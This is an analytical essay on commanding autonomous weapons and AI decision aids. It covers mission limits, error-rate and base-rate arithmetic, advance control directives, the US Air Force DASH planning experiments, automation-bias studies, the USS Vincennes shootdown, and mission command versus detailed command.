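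The table lists five common limits, with examples for a drone that hunts radars, and shows what has to work for each limit to hold.

| Control measure | Example | What has to work |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Stay inside a box 5 kilometres on each side | Navigation |
| Duration | Stop searching after 2 hours | A clock, or a limited fuel load |
| Target type | Attack only air-defence radars | Recognition of targets |
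| Number of engagements | Attack once | A counter, or a single warhead |
| Abort conditions | Break off if a civilian aircraft comes near | Detection of the condition |

Limits on area and duration hold even when the weapon misinterprets its sensor data. A limit on target type is only as reliable as the weapon's ability to recognise targets, so a recognition error can lead it to attack something the limit was meant to exclude. Abort conditions have a similar weakness. A weapon set to break off its attack when an aircraft is present will not do so if it fails to detect the aircraft.

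Existing weapons with autonomous functions are generally limited to a narrow type of target and a restricted setting. Cherry and Johnson mention the Israeli Harpy and the American HARM missile, which attack radars; the C-RAM gun system, which shoots down incoming rockets and shells; and the LRASM missile, which attacks ships. In each case a person decides to use the weapon against a class of target, and the weapon selects the individual object. A sensor can pick out a radar by the signal it emits, but a lorry carrying ammunition may look exactly like one carrying food.

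The 2017 text of Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a period that fits the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or request operator input before continuing, and it can make that request only while its communications link works.

### How area and time affect the risk of error

A worked example shows how much difference limits on area and duration can make. Suppose an autonomous weapon searches 100 square kilometres for 4 hours, looking for military vehicles. It meets half a civilian vehicle per square kilometre per hour, and it wrongly attacks 1 in every 1,000 that it meets. The number of encounters is

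*n* = 0.5 × 100 × 4 = 200

If *p* is the chance of error in each encounter and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 1 − 0.999<sup>200</sup> ≈ 18%

Now suppose the commander cuts the area to 25 square kilometres and the time to 2 hours. The number of encounters drops to 25 and the chance of an error to 2.5%. The risk falls because the weapon has an eighth as many opportunities to misidentify a vehicle, even though it is no better at recognising them.

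| | Encounters | Chance of at least one error if *p* is 1 in 1,000 | If *p* is 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 square kilometres, 4 hours | 200 | 18% | 87% |
| 25 square kilometres, 2 hours | 25 | 2.5% | 22% |

The last column matters because commanders are unlikely to know the true error rate. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 encounters in a row without a mistake, and the test vehicles would have to resemble those the weapon meets in war. An enemy who disguises launchers as delivery vans could raise the true rate well above the tested one. If the true rate is 1 in 100, the larger mission is more likely than not to produce at least one error, while the smaller mission has a better than three in four chance of avoiding any.

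Errors may not be independent either. If the weapon mistakes one model of van for a missile launcher, it will probably do so repeatedly in a town where many people drive that model. A cap on engagements does little to prevent the first mistake, but it limits how many times the weapon can repeat it.

The smaller mission is less effective militarily, because the weapon searches less ground and may miss its real targets. The commander could make up for this by flying eight small missions one after another, with 200 encounters in total, as many as in the single large mission. If nobody checked the results between missions, the overall risk would be the same. But a commander who checks them after each flight regains some of the feedback that is missing while the weapon is away, and can cancel the remaining missions if something goes wrong.

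### From target list to launch

Cherry and Johnson use the 2013 edition of the US joint targeting doctrine to explain where in the targeting process a commander would make such choices. The process has six phases, which can overlap and repeat. Suppose a commander is considering a loitering munition to attack enemy air-defence radars. This weapon circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it.

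1. *Objectives and guidance.* The commander states the purpose of the operation, for example to open a safe corridor for aircraft. The rules of engagement may restrict the munition's targets, range and time on station.
2. *Target development.* The staff identifies radars whose loss would serve that purpose, and checks that each is a lawful target. It puts them on a target list, or on a restricted list if an attack needs special conditions.
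3. *Capabilities analysis.* The staff compares the munition with the other weapons available, estimating how well each would work and how much harm it would do to civilians. These estimates apply to particular conditions, so the staff has to revise them when conditions change.
4. *Decision.* The commander approves, rejects or modifies the plan, and has to judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.
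5. *Mission planning and execution.* The unit that owns the munition works out the details and launches it. This phase contains a smaller cycle of six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.
6. *Combat assessment.* The staff judges whether the attacks are achieving what the commander wanted, and uses the results in the next round.

The process is most demanding when an unexpected target appears during the fifth phase. In the "target" step, people quickly repeat the second, third and fourth phases by confirming that the object is a lawful target, choosing a weapon, estimating the harm to civilians and asking a commander for approval. When a loitering munition finds an unlisted radar, no person does this work. Cherry and Johnson think an autonomous system might perform any or all of the six steps, provided that it is designed, tested and certified for them and complies with the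 law.

They also point out that approval in the fourth phase remains valid only while the facts behind it remain true. Until the attack, the commander has to reconsider if new information suggests more harm to civilians. But when a munition is out of contact, the commander can't call off the attack. Someone who approves such a flight is in effect approving every attack the munition might make inside its box, possibly on an unlisted radar next to a house that nobody has assessed. That is easier to justify for a two-hour flight over a few square kilometres of desert than for a long search over a town.

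### Advance control directives

Devitt wants commanders to write these decisions down in what she calls an advance control directive. She takes the idea from medicine, where patients have used advance care directives since the 1970s to refuse treatments such as tube feeding, in case they later cannot decide for themselves. A commander is in a similar position when a weapon will act too fast to follow, too slowly to hold anyone's attention, or out of radio contact.

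Before writing the directive, the commander takes part in advance control planning with lawyers, engineers, simulation experts and experienced operators. They run the system through many simulated missions, slowing down a fast system so that people can examine each decision and speeding up a slow one so that they stay alert. The directive then describes:

- what the system can do, and in what terrain and weather;
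- which missions it may carry out, within what limits and under what law;
- the commander's goals and attitude to risk;
- who is responsible for which functions, from the manufacturer to the people near the system;
- how to keep the system safe, recover it if damaged and record what it did.

Devitt adds that a directive should cover failures to act as well as actions. For example, someone has to decide before an autonomous vessel leaves port whether it should stop to help a stranded boat full of civilians, even if that would reveal its position.

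To show that a directive can cover the whole of command, she goes through the eight functions of command and control that van Creveld listed in 1985. She divides each between people, who do part of it in advance, and the machine, which does the rest during the mission.

| Van Creveld's function | People, in advance | The system, during the mission |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting information | Gather what they know about their own forces, the enemy, weather and terrain | Senses current conditions and notes differences |
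| Storing, filtering and displaying it | Build a digital copy of the battlefield | Processes information on board |
| Assessing the situation | Work through scenarios at different speeds | Compares sensor data with those scenarios |
| Analysing objectives and finding means | Compare ways to reach each objective | Uses the means set out in the directive |
| Deciding | Set the options and what triggers them | Chooses among them, for instance after losing fuel |
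| Planning | Lay out a sequence of actions | Carries out the sequence |
| Issuing orders and checking that recipients understand them | Test the orders on the system in simulation | Executes them within set limits |
| Monitoring | Adjust the settings after simulated missions | Records its actions and reports when contact resumes |

The division works better for some functions than for others. Gathering information about terrain in advance is ordinary staff work. Monitoring is harder to split, because the commander watches a simulation before the mission and reads the record afterward, but receives no feedback during the mission itself. A simulation can also show how the system responds to the orders only in scenarios that somebody thought to include.

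Devitt raises this last problem herself. Doctors have decades of experience with advance care directives, and much evidence suggests that the directives have not led to the outcomes that matter. A patient's condition changes quickly near the end of life, and discussing every combination of illness and treatment beforehand is very hard. War is at least as unpredictable, and she cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led the British to disaster.

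She replies that autonomous systems are not people, and that people can limit what the systems do. People may be able to plan adequately for some of a system's functions even if they could not plan for all of them. Unlike a patient, the system won't change its mind or depart from what the directive authorises.

The first half of this reply is stronger than the second. A directive for a torpedo sent to disable one ship, which is one of Devitt's examples, has to cover far fewer situations than one for a drone over a city. But a system's inability to depart from its directive is an advantage only while the directive fits the situation. A British officer at Goose Green could abandon the phased plan, whereas a machine would have continued with it unless someone had written a suitable exception. The reply therefore supports using directives for narrow tasks in simple surroundings, but gives little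 reason to rely on them elsewhere.

Phillips and colleagues also doubt that anyone can load a complete plan into a machine. Their solution is to give an automated command post its goals and let it learn from the fighting how to achieve them. They acknowledge that it might at first cause more civilian casualties than human planners would, before improving and outperforming them. They illustrate this with a hypothetical graph, so neither prediction is based on data. A commander who relied on such a system would also lose much of what makes a directive useful, because nobody could read in advance what the machine was going to do.

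### Machines that write plans

In the DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), the US Air Force has tested whether software can do some of the planning for commanders. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, the series began in Las Vegas in April 2025 with a two-week event where operators and programmers developed prototypes together.

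Henley (2025), in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, describes the second experiment, held in August, for the public affairs office of an Air Force command and control wing. Seven teams, six of them from industry, built software to choose the best available weapon for a target. The developers first watched crews do the job without help, and the final demonstrations compared crews working alone with crews using the software. The software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as the human crews. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

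Henley reports that the software was about as accurate as people after only two weeks of development. In one case, 70 percent of the recommendations were valid, and a single change to the algorithm would have raised that to more than 90 percent. Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, was more cautious. Speaking to reporters, he estimated that the machines were about 400 times faster than human staff but said that not all their plans would work (Breaking Defense, 2025). TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts his tone with the enthusiasm of the Air Force's press release.

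The third experiment set a broader task. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain worked with seven teams on whole courses of action, such as how to move aircraft to new bases or strike a distant target. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, gives these results:

| | Time to produce courses of action | Share viable and tactically valid |
|---|---|---|
| People | About 19 minutes | 48% |
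| Machines | Under 1 minute | 97% for the best |

The comparison favours the machines because it sets the best of them against typical human performance. Henley gives no average for the machines, and does not say how many plans the judges examined or how they decided which were valid. The simulation did not fully include weather, so people introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. The organisers observed no hallucinations (false or irrelevant output). Breaking Defense (2026) contrasts this with subtle errors in other Air Force tests of planning software. One operator, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the plans "about 80% solutions", imperfect but a good foundation.

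The results are good evidence that software can propose plans much faster than a staff can, but weaker evidence that commanders will make better decisions, because people still have to choose among the proposals. The second experiment produced 6,000 solutions to 20 problems, or about 300 for each. If 70 percent of those 300 were valid, 90 would be unworkable, and an officer who spent a minute checking each solution would need five hours. The officer could ask the software to rank the options, but would then have to trust the ranking.

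A commander who accepts a finished plan also misses some of the learning that the Marine Corps considers the main benefit of planning. Nguyen's crew built on the machine's output, which preserves part of that benefit. But the published results of the two experiments measure how quickly people and machines produced plans, how many they produced and whether the plans were valid. They do not show how well the operators coped after a plan failed.

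## Assessing information from people and machines

To notice that a plan is failing, a commander needs to know what is happening. The further the commander is from the fighting, the more of that information comes from other people or from machines.

### From raw data to understanding

The U.S. Marine Corps divides information into four classes. The table illustrates each class with an enemy column like the one in the VERBAL IMAGE story. Some of the details are invented.

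| Class | Example | What turns it into the next class |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Radar echoes from moving vehicles | Processing |
| Processed data | Thirty symbols moving south on a map | Cognition |
| Knowledge | An enemy mechanised battalion is using a track that planners had judged impassable | Judgment |
| Understanding | The enemy wants to split the division, and there is still time to meet the column at a crossroads | |

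Processing means applying a set procedure, such as translating a message or plotting coordinates, and machines often do it faster than people. Cognition means working out what the data mean and how reliable, relevant and important they are. The Marine Corps calls this mainly a human activity but accepts that software can help. In judgment, the commander uses experience and intuition to fill the remaining gaps, and so understand why something is happening and anticipate what comes next.

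Each step also leaves the commander with fewer things to consider. VERBAL IMAGE opens with Major Gustafson, a new intelligence officer, who brings pages of printouts to his first briefing and starts with the expected rainfall. His colonel stops him and asks whether the helicopters can fly in this weather and whether the tanks will get stuck in the mud. The colonel is right to want conclusions, but if Gustafson says only that the tanks can move, the colonel can't tell whether the answer is based on a soil survey or a guess.

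Earlier judgments can determine which data a division collects, although the hierarchy makes information look as if it only travels upward, from sensors to the commander's mind. In the same story, somebody had already judged part of the map impassable, so hardly anyone watched it, and the enemy battalion drove through unseen. More sensors would not have helped unless someone had pointed one at that area.

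### The three pictures

According to the Marine Corps, people think in images more readily than in data, and a commander needs three of them:

- The *close-up* shows what subordinates are going through and how much more the commander can ask of them. The Israeli general Yshayahor Gavish said after the 1967 war that there was "no alternative to looking into a subordinate's eyes".
- The *overall picture* shows where the forces are, how events fit together and how far the situation is from the goal.
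- The *enemy's view* is the action as the opposing commander probably sees it. It is partly guesswork, but it helps in predicting the enemy's next move.

A squad leader or a fighter pilot may be able to form all three by looking around. A general has to choose between the front, which gives the best close-up, and a command post, which gives the best overall picture. Lieutenant Colonel Hewson had an overall picture but no close-up when he ordered a platoon into a thicket that his computer map didn't show.

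Commanders find it harder to judge the condition of an autonomous weapon than that of a
person. An exhausted lieutenant sounds exhausted on the radio, but a drone with mud on its lens may send reports in exactly the same format as a drone with a clean one. Commanders also have to consider what the enemy knows about the weapon. An enemy who knows that a drone recognises launchers by their outline can build plywood decoys.

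### Delay, distortion and the directed telescope

Each relay adds delay and distortion to a report, and these build up quickly. Suppose a report passes through four people, each of whom takes five minutes and has a 90% chance of passing on the essential point correctly. It arrives 20 minutes late, and the chance that it is still correct is 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or about 66%.

The Marine Corps points out that people who see something for themselves have a sense of how certain they are, but that this sense is usually lost when the information reaches someone else. An impressive display makes the problem worse because it makes weak information look reliable.

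One old remedy is the directed telescope, which is a trusted observer or sensor that watches selected events and reports straight to the commander. The commander may point it at the enemy, the terrain or friendly forces. Its reports supplement the normal ones, so the commander can compare the two. If used badly, it can make subordinates feel spied on and damage their trust. In VERBAL IMAGE, the commander of the whole Marine force wants to personally question the pilots who found the enemy column, but they have already taken off again.

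A camera drone is a cheap directed telescope, and it bypasses most of the people who might delay or garble a report. But if software on the drone classifies what the camera sees, the commander no longer has a direct view, because the software has done the processing and some of the cognition. If headquarters receives only the words "missile launcher", nobody there can tell that trees hid half of the vehicle. Sending the picture with the label would partly restore the direct view, particularly if someone looks at the picture before reading the label.

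### Why most alerts can be wrong

A classifier can be very accurate and still be wrong most of the time when it raises an alert. Suppose 1 object in 100 is a target. The classifier detects 95% of targets and wrongly flags 2% of everything else. In a search of 10,000 objects, there are 100 targets, and it flags 95 of them. It also flags 2% of the other 9,900 objects, which is 198. That makes 293 alerts, and the share that is right is

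95 / (95 + 198) ≈ 32%

Two out of three alerts are false because harmless objects far outnumber targets, so even a small error rate produces many mistakes. This result depends heavily on the base rate, which is the proportion of targets among the objects.

| Base rate | Correct alerts per 10,000 objects | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 950 | 180 | 84% |
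| 1 in 100 | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5 | 200 | 5% |

The same classifier could do well in a trial where every tenth vehicle is a target and badly on a commuter road where almost none are. A commander who hears that it is "95 percent accurate" still needs to know its rate of false alerts and how common targets are in the area.

At a base rate of 1 in 100, a classifier that found every target would raise the share of correct alerts only from 32% to 34%. Cutting the rate of false flags from 2% to 0.2% instead would raise it to 83%. The commander can also raise the base rate by using the system only where civilian traffic is rare, which is another reason for tight limits on where it operates.

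The absence of an alert is much more reliable than an alert. Of the 9,707 objects that the classifier does not flag, only 5 are targets. The classifier is therefore much more useful for deciding where people need not look than for deciding what to attack.

A human sentry with the same error rates would be wrong just as often. But a sentry can't examine 10,000 objects in an hour, and might mention that the vehicle was far away and the light was poor.

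### Repeated alerts from one sensor

An operator who doubts an alert may wait to see whether the system flags the object again. If the second alert were independent of the first, about 90 of the 100 targets would trigger two alerts, compared with 4 of the 9,900 other objects, so 96% of the double alerts would be right.

However, alerts from the same sensor are rarely independent. If the software mistakes a tractor for a missile launcher because of the shape of its trailer, it will probably make the same mistake a second later. At worst, every wrongly flagged object is flagged again, and the share of correct alerts stays at 32%. Even if only half of the wrongly flagged objects are flagged again, there are 99 false double alerts and about 90 correct ones, so fewer than half of the double alerts are correct.

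A camera that takes 30 pictures a second can produce 30 alerts a second about one tractor, and an operator might mistake the repetition for stronger evidence. The same error occurs when a headquarters receives one drone's report from two other headquarters and counts it as two sources. Confirmation has to come from a source likely to fail in a different way, such as a radar, or a person who is looking from another direction and has not heard the first report.

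### Experiments on automation bias

Checking a machine's alerts only helps if the people checking them are willing to disagree with the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. People who have it may follow wrong advice, or fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when there is good evidence that it is reliable.

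*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this in a military setting, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds and could not see the whole aircraft. In most of these rounds they then received advice from a supposed teammate, either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

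Participants changed 23 percent of their answers after receiving advice. With AI advice, the predicted rate was 20 percent for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI. It rose to 25 percent for those with somewhat more and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

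A changed answer isn't necessarily a mistake, though, since half of the advice was right. Participants also averaged only 2.65 out of 5 in practice, barely better than chance, so it may have been sensible to take any help offered. The curve is better evidence about who accepts AI advice than about who trusts it too much.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, look at right and wrong advice separately. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison covers AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check it.

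| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all rounds counted | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not follow correct advice, as a share of all rounds counted | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The adjusted figures allow for differences in age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and background in AI. The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice, but about as likely not to follow correct advice. They also paid more attention to testing, switching in 8.5 percent of cases when the adviser had been extensively tested but in only 4.6 percent when testing was still under way. The public barely distinguished between the two.

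The 45 percent figure probably overstates algorithm aversion. The researchers counted 1,592 rounds for the public, which is almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which those participants would have received any AI advice (702 × 5 × 0.45 ≈ 1,580). The cadets' total fits the same pattern. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which a participant's first answer was already correct, so there was nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer.

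The comparison also cannot establish that military training made the difference. The cadets answered three years after the public, knew more about AI, and scored 77 percent in practice, compared with the public's 52 percent. They were also students answering a survey and were not under fire. Because participants always answered before they got advice, the experiment could not measure the other form of automation bias, in which a person overlooks something because no alarm sounds. That form matters a great deal when someone has to watch a machine for hours.

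There is still some support for training. Balis and O'Neill (2022) argue in *Trust in AI*, a paper for the British defence institute RUSI, that commanders should learn how far to trust a system's inputs, process and outputs. The cadets' response to information about testing is a small example of that skill. However, Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a machine that was constantly very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Improving a classifier may therefore make people worse at catching the errors it still makes.

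Overreliance on automation has contributed to deaths. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which failures of the Patriot missile system's automatic tracking and identification helped to kill three people. Established practice had favoured the automatic settings. In 1988, an American crew had made the opposite kind of mistake by misreading correct data from a machine.

### The USS Vincennes

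On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and killed everyone on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. It carried Aegis, a system that combines long-range radar, computers and missiles. The official inquiry is Fogarty's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). Admiral William Crowe, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of it that Aegis had performed as designed and that its sensor data were accurate.

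The crew first misidentified the aircraft. Aircraft carry transponders that reply to an electronic challenge, and a "Mode II" reply indicates a military aircraft. An operator challenged the airliner soon after take-off, received a Mode II reply and announced an F-14 fighter. Crowe thought the reply might have come from another aircraft, because the equipment did not follow the airliner automatically and the operator had left it set on the airfield. In *The Fog of War*, Cox (2018), the director of the US Navy's history office, considers an F-14 on the ground the most likely source. The ship also received the airliner's civilian signal, but Iranian military aircraft were known to transmit both military and civilian signals. A sailor checked the flight schedule but overlooked the flight, partly because it was 27 minutes late and the two airports were in different time zones.

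In the last half-minute before Captain Rogers decided to fire, a crew member wrongly reported that the aircraft was descending, as it might in an attack. It was climbing, and was above 13,000 feet when he fired. Three others supported the report, but Crowe noted that they may not have reached that conclusion independently. If they had simply accepted what they heard, their support gave the captain no further evidence that the aircraft was descending.

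According to Cox, the cause was a mix-up of track numbers. The computer had given the airliner a new number and reassigned its old one, 4474, to a US Navy jet that was descending over the Gulf of Oman. Rogers asked about 4474, and the crew correctly told him that it was descending. This would explain a great deal, but it is less certain than Cox suggests. Crowe wrote that the investigators could not satisfactorily explain the reports of a descent, and *The Vicennes incident* examines the mix-up as one possible explanation.

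Commander David Carlson, on the nearby frigate Sides, independently concluded that the aircraft was an airliner. He saw that it was climbing and emitted no signals typical of an F-14, and it did not react when he aimed his missile radar at it to provoke a response. But he assumed that the Vincennes had a better picture than he did because it had Aegis, so he did not give Rogers the one report that might have corrected the Vincennes crew.

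The incorrect information then passed up the chain of command. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* recounts that Crowe had first told the public that Aegis tracked the aircraft at 520 miles per hour and 7,500 feet, descending. The recorded data reportedly showed about 400 miles per hour and 12,000 feet, climbing. Fogarty's team attributed the misreadings to the stress of combat.

Crowe believed that Rogers would probably have fired even without these errors. Without the F-14 label, the aircraft would still have been categorized as "unidentified assumed hostile". It was also flying toward the ship and not answering warnings, and Rogers had less than five minutes to decide. Crowe's view is plausible, but he was also defending the Navy. He had said publicly that the ship was in international waters and later admitted that it was not. Cox adds that some other officers in the area thought Rogers's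 aggressiveness had put him in that position. The default category also deserves some of the blame, because under it a lack of information about an aircraft counted as a reason to shoot.

The case appears in the automation literature as an example of algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this. That contradicts Crowe, who wrote in his endorsement that Aegis was never meant to identify types of aircraft and left that to people. Aegis gave the crew correct measurements but no identification to reject, and the crew misread the measurements or matched them to the wrong aircraft. Among other remedies, Crowe proposed a display that would show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, so that people under stress would no longer have to work it out from changing numbers. In the Marine Corps's terms, he wanted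 the machine to do more of the processing.

### Can a machine exercise judgment?

In 1996 the Marine Corps called judgment "a purely human skill". It wrote that no artificial intelligence of the time was capable of it, and that nobody could reduce it to rules, however complex. The argument about rules is much weaker now because neural networks, as Balis and O'Neill explain, learn from data and can recognise patterns where there are no clear rules. Given enough examples, a network might learn part of a general's skill in assessing a battle, even if the general cannot explain how he does it.

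In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, James Johnson (2022) argues against machine judgment, starting from Boyd's idea that observations mean little without orientation. He says automation works well when information is good and the required judgments are fairly predictable. Neither condition holds in war, partly because the enemy reacts to whatever one does. Command also involves intentions, law and moral leadership, which Johnson regards as intrinsically human.

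He expects that attempts to assign prediction to machines and judgment to people will break down as commanders come to depend on the software. For example, software that ranks targets has already weighed each target's military value against other considerations, so an officer who approves the top entry may be adding very little judgment.

Johnson's warning about this division of work is more convincing than his argument from unpredictability. People can't predict the course of a war either, as the Marine Corps insists. A machine should be compared with a person who has the same reports and the same amount of time. Even trained people can do badly, as the crew of the Vincennes did with accurate data and five minutes to decide.

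Recent results weaken the claim that only people can do the more demanding parts of assessment. In the US Air Force's third DASH experiment, the best planning software produced viable plans more often than people did. Producing a viable plan requires weighing fuel, distance, weapons and threats against each other, which is much more demanding than formatting data. Kahn and colleagues also describe the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources to help the US military find targets. Using it, twenty people in an Army corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand people during the Iraq war. In 2026, US Central Command reportedly used it extensively against Iran, and information that had once taken hours or days to reach senior commanders reached them in minutes.

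The DASH results and the figures for Maven show gains in speed, staffing and the quality of plans, and in both cases people still made the final judgments. Neither comes from a direct test of how well software judges an enemy's intentions compared with commanders. Such a test would give commanders and software the same late and contradictory reports, some of them planted by the enemy, in a situation unlike any the software had trained on. Researchers could then compare both assessments with what the enemy had really intended.

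Such a test could show whether a person or a machine assesses a battle more accurately. The question of how many civilian deaths a bridge is worth has no correct answer, so the test could not settle it. A commander may well come to rely on a machine to report what the enemy is doing, but will still be personally accountable for the decision about the bridge.

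## Commanding under uncertainty, and whether a machine can be given intent

Commanders usually have to decide before they have all the information they want. The U.S. Marine Corps calls the need to deal with uncertainty the "defining problem" of command and control, and ranks time second.

### Uncertainty and time

Uncertainty here means doubt that blocks action or threatens to block it. A commander may doubt the facts, such as where the enemy is and how strong it is. A commander who is sure of the facts may still doubt what they mean, for example whether a column driving south is attacking or escaping. Even a commander who reads the enemy correctly may not know which of many possible events will follow.

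More sensors mainly help commanders establish the facts, and they don't always do even that. In VERBAL IMAGE, the staff at an air command centre can call up satellite feeds, intelligence summaries from Washington and several days of tactical reports. Their software turns these into estimates of where the enemy is and where it is heading, each with a reliability score. The best estimate scores 45 percent, and most score in the twenties and thirties. At one point the screen shows a row of power lines blowing in the wind as a stream of enemy helicopters.

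The Marine Corps gives two reasons why no amount of information would remove a commander's uncertainty. People on both sides behave unpredictably, and because each side acts on its own will, the fighting keeps producing situations that neither could have foreseen.

Waiting for more information also has a price. What the commander already knows goes out of date, and the enemy uses the same time to act. Suppose a headquarters is trying to locate an enemy column. After it has collected reports for *t* minutes, gaps in the reports leave the position uncertain by 80/*t* kilometres. The column moves at 12 kilometres per hour, so it may have moved 0.2*t* kilometres since collection began. The total uncertainty in kilometres is

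*U* = 80/*t* + 0.2*t*

| Minutes spent collecting | Uncertainty from gaps | Uncertainty from movement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| 20 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 40 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 80 | 1 | 16 | 17 |

The best moment to decide is after 20 minutes, when the two kinds of uncertainty are equal. Waiting longer makes the picture worse. If the column moved four times as fast, the best moment would come after 10 minutes, and the uncertainty would be 16 kilometres instead of 8. A faster enemy therefore forces the commander to decide sooner and with a worse picture. These numbers are invented. A real staff would do somewhat better by giving more weight to the newest reports, but it would still face the trade-off.

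### Two answers to a shortage of information

Van Creveld argued that an organisation with too little information for its task has only two conceivable responses. It can process more information, or it can arrange itself and the task so that it needs less. If it does neither, it will perform worse. The Marine Corps quotes this argument at the head of its chapter on theory.

The claim is nearly right, but an organisation can combine the two, and a commander at war can also jam or deceive the enemy to worsen the other side's shortage of information. This may make the gaps in the commander's own information matter less, though it does not fill them.

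Ammunition supply illustrates the choice. A headquarters could ask ten companies every hour how much they have fired and calculate each delivery, or it could give every company two days' stock and wait for requests. The second method needs far fewer messages but ties up more ammunition and trucks.

Van Creveld's first answer leads to *detailed command*. To make up for a lack of information, the commander builds an organisation that can collect and process a great deal of it. Reports go up to the person with the fullest picture, who sends down explicit orders. Subordinates have to follow these closely because the plan depends on each of them being where headquarters expects. The method is slow because reports and orders have to pass through the chain of command, and it works badly when communications fail. Faster processing reduces uncertainty less than proportionally. In the example above,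 a staff that closed the gaps four times as quickly would only halve the remaining uncertainty, from 8 kilometres to 4.

The second answer leads to *mission command*, in which the commander states the task and the intent behind it, and subordinates choose the method. Less information has to be passed on, because the people who have it make the decisions. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* (Simonetti and Tripodi, 2020) traces the practice largely to Helmuth von Moltke the Elder, the nineteenth-century Prussian general, who preferred broad directives to detailed orders. Mission command requires more of leaders at every level, long training, and people who know one another well enough to coordinate in a few words.

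The Marine Corps treats the two methods as the ends of a spectrum. The right point on it depends on the task, the enemy and, perhaps most of all, the qualities of the subordinates. The Marines favour mission command for the overall conduct of operations.

### Connors and Takashima

VERBAL IMAGE compares a lieutenant under detailed command with a captain who works by mission command. Lieutenant Colonel Hewson's battalion tells Lieutenant Connors which hill to take and when, but nothing about the enemy there or why the hill matters. When she finds it empty, she can suggest only that her platoon walk up. She can hear a battle in the distance, but she doesn't know what her superiors are trying to achieve, so she could not have made good use of more freedom.

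Captain Takashima's plan becomes useless when he learns of the enemy column, but he knows the force was meant to find the main enemy body and destroy it. That aim still makes sense, though the force will have to pursue it farther south than anyone expected. An intent can outlast a plan because it describes a result without specifying the terrain along the way. Later that day, a colonel on the division staff reviews the long list of things that now have to change and notes with relief that the commander's intent is not among them.

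Takashima was also a classmate of the pilot who brings him the news, and the two once worked through a map exercise in which a regiment wheeled round to hit an enemy in the flank. When Takashima names Culverin Crossroads, the pilot knows at once what he has in mind.

Takashima does not give everyone the same freedom, though. Second Lieutenant Dandridge, his least experienced platoon commander, reports enemy movement on his flank. Asked whether his platoon is in position, Dandridge hesitates and answers "pretty much", which Takashima takes to mean no. Takashima sends his gunnery sergeant to look around, report back and perhaps make a few tactful suggestions. A commander who practises mission command still supervises, more closely where there is less reason for confidence, and would need to do the same with a machine.

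The story illustrates the doctrine but is not evidence for it, because the Marine Corps decided how it would end. If the column had been a feint, Takashima would have urged his battalion to turn the wrong way, and Hewson's attachment to the plan would look like steadiness. The case for mission command rests on the argument about information. That argument holds when the person on the spot knows more about what matters than headquarters does, which is common in a confused battle and much less common in air traffic scheduling.

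### Why decisions move upward

Simonetti and Tripodi, an Italian officer and a scholar, fear that technology may end mission command, because senior leaders who can watch distant units in real time are tempted to direct them. The commander then stops being a coach who guides a team and becomes a chess player who moves the pieces. They contrast the German 7th Panzer Division, which made its own decisions in France in 1940, with the US 1st Marine Division, whose advance into Iraq in 2003 the entire chain of command followed from afar. They add that in Afghanistan the theatre commander often had to approve targets for squad and platoon operations.

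They expect automation to strengthen the trend. Machines will speed up observing, orienting and acting, and the decisions left to people will move to the top of the chain of command. Political leaders may come to treat software as an oracle and bypass their experienced staffs, and may find it easier to start a war that seems to put none of their own troops at risk.

The Iraq example is the weaker of the two, because watching a division is not the same as directing it. Simonetti and Tripodi themselves write that the division commander's autonomy was up to his superiors. The German army of 1940 is also a questionable example of freedom, since one of its generals threatened drivers' commanders with death for leaving their assigned roads. Afghanistan is better evidence of centralisation, but senior officers there may have kept the decision because they worried about civilian deaths, with the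 technology only making this possible. Lieutenant Connors curses the system that reports her position, but similarly decides that the problem in her battalion is how her superiors use it.

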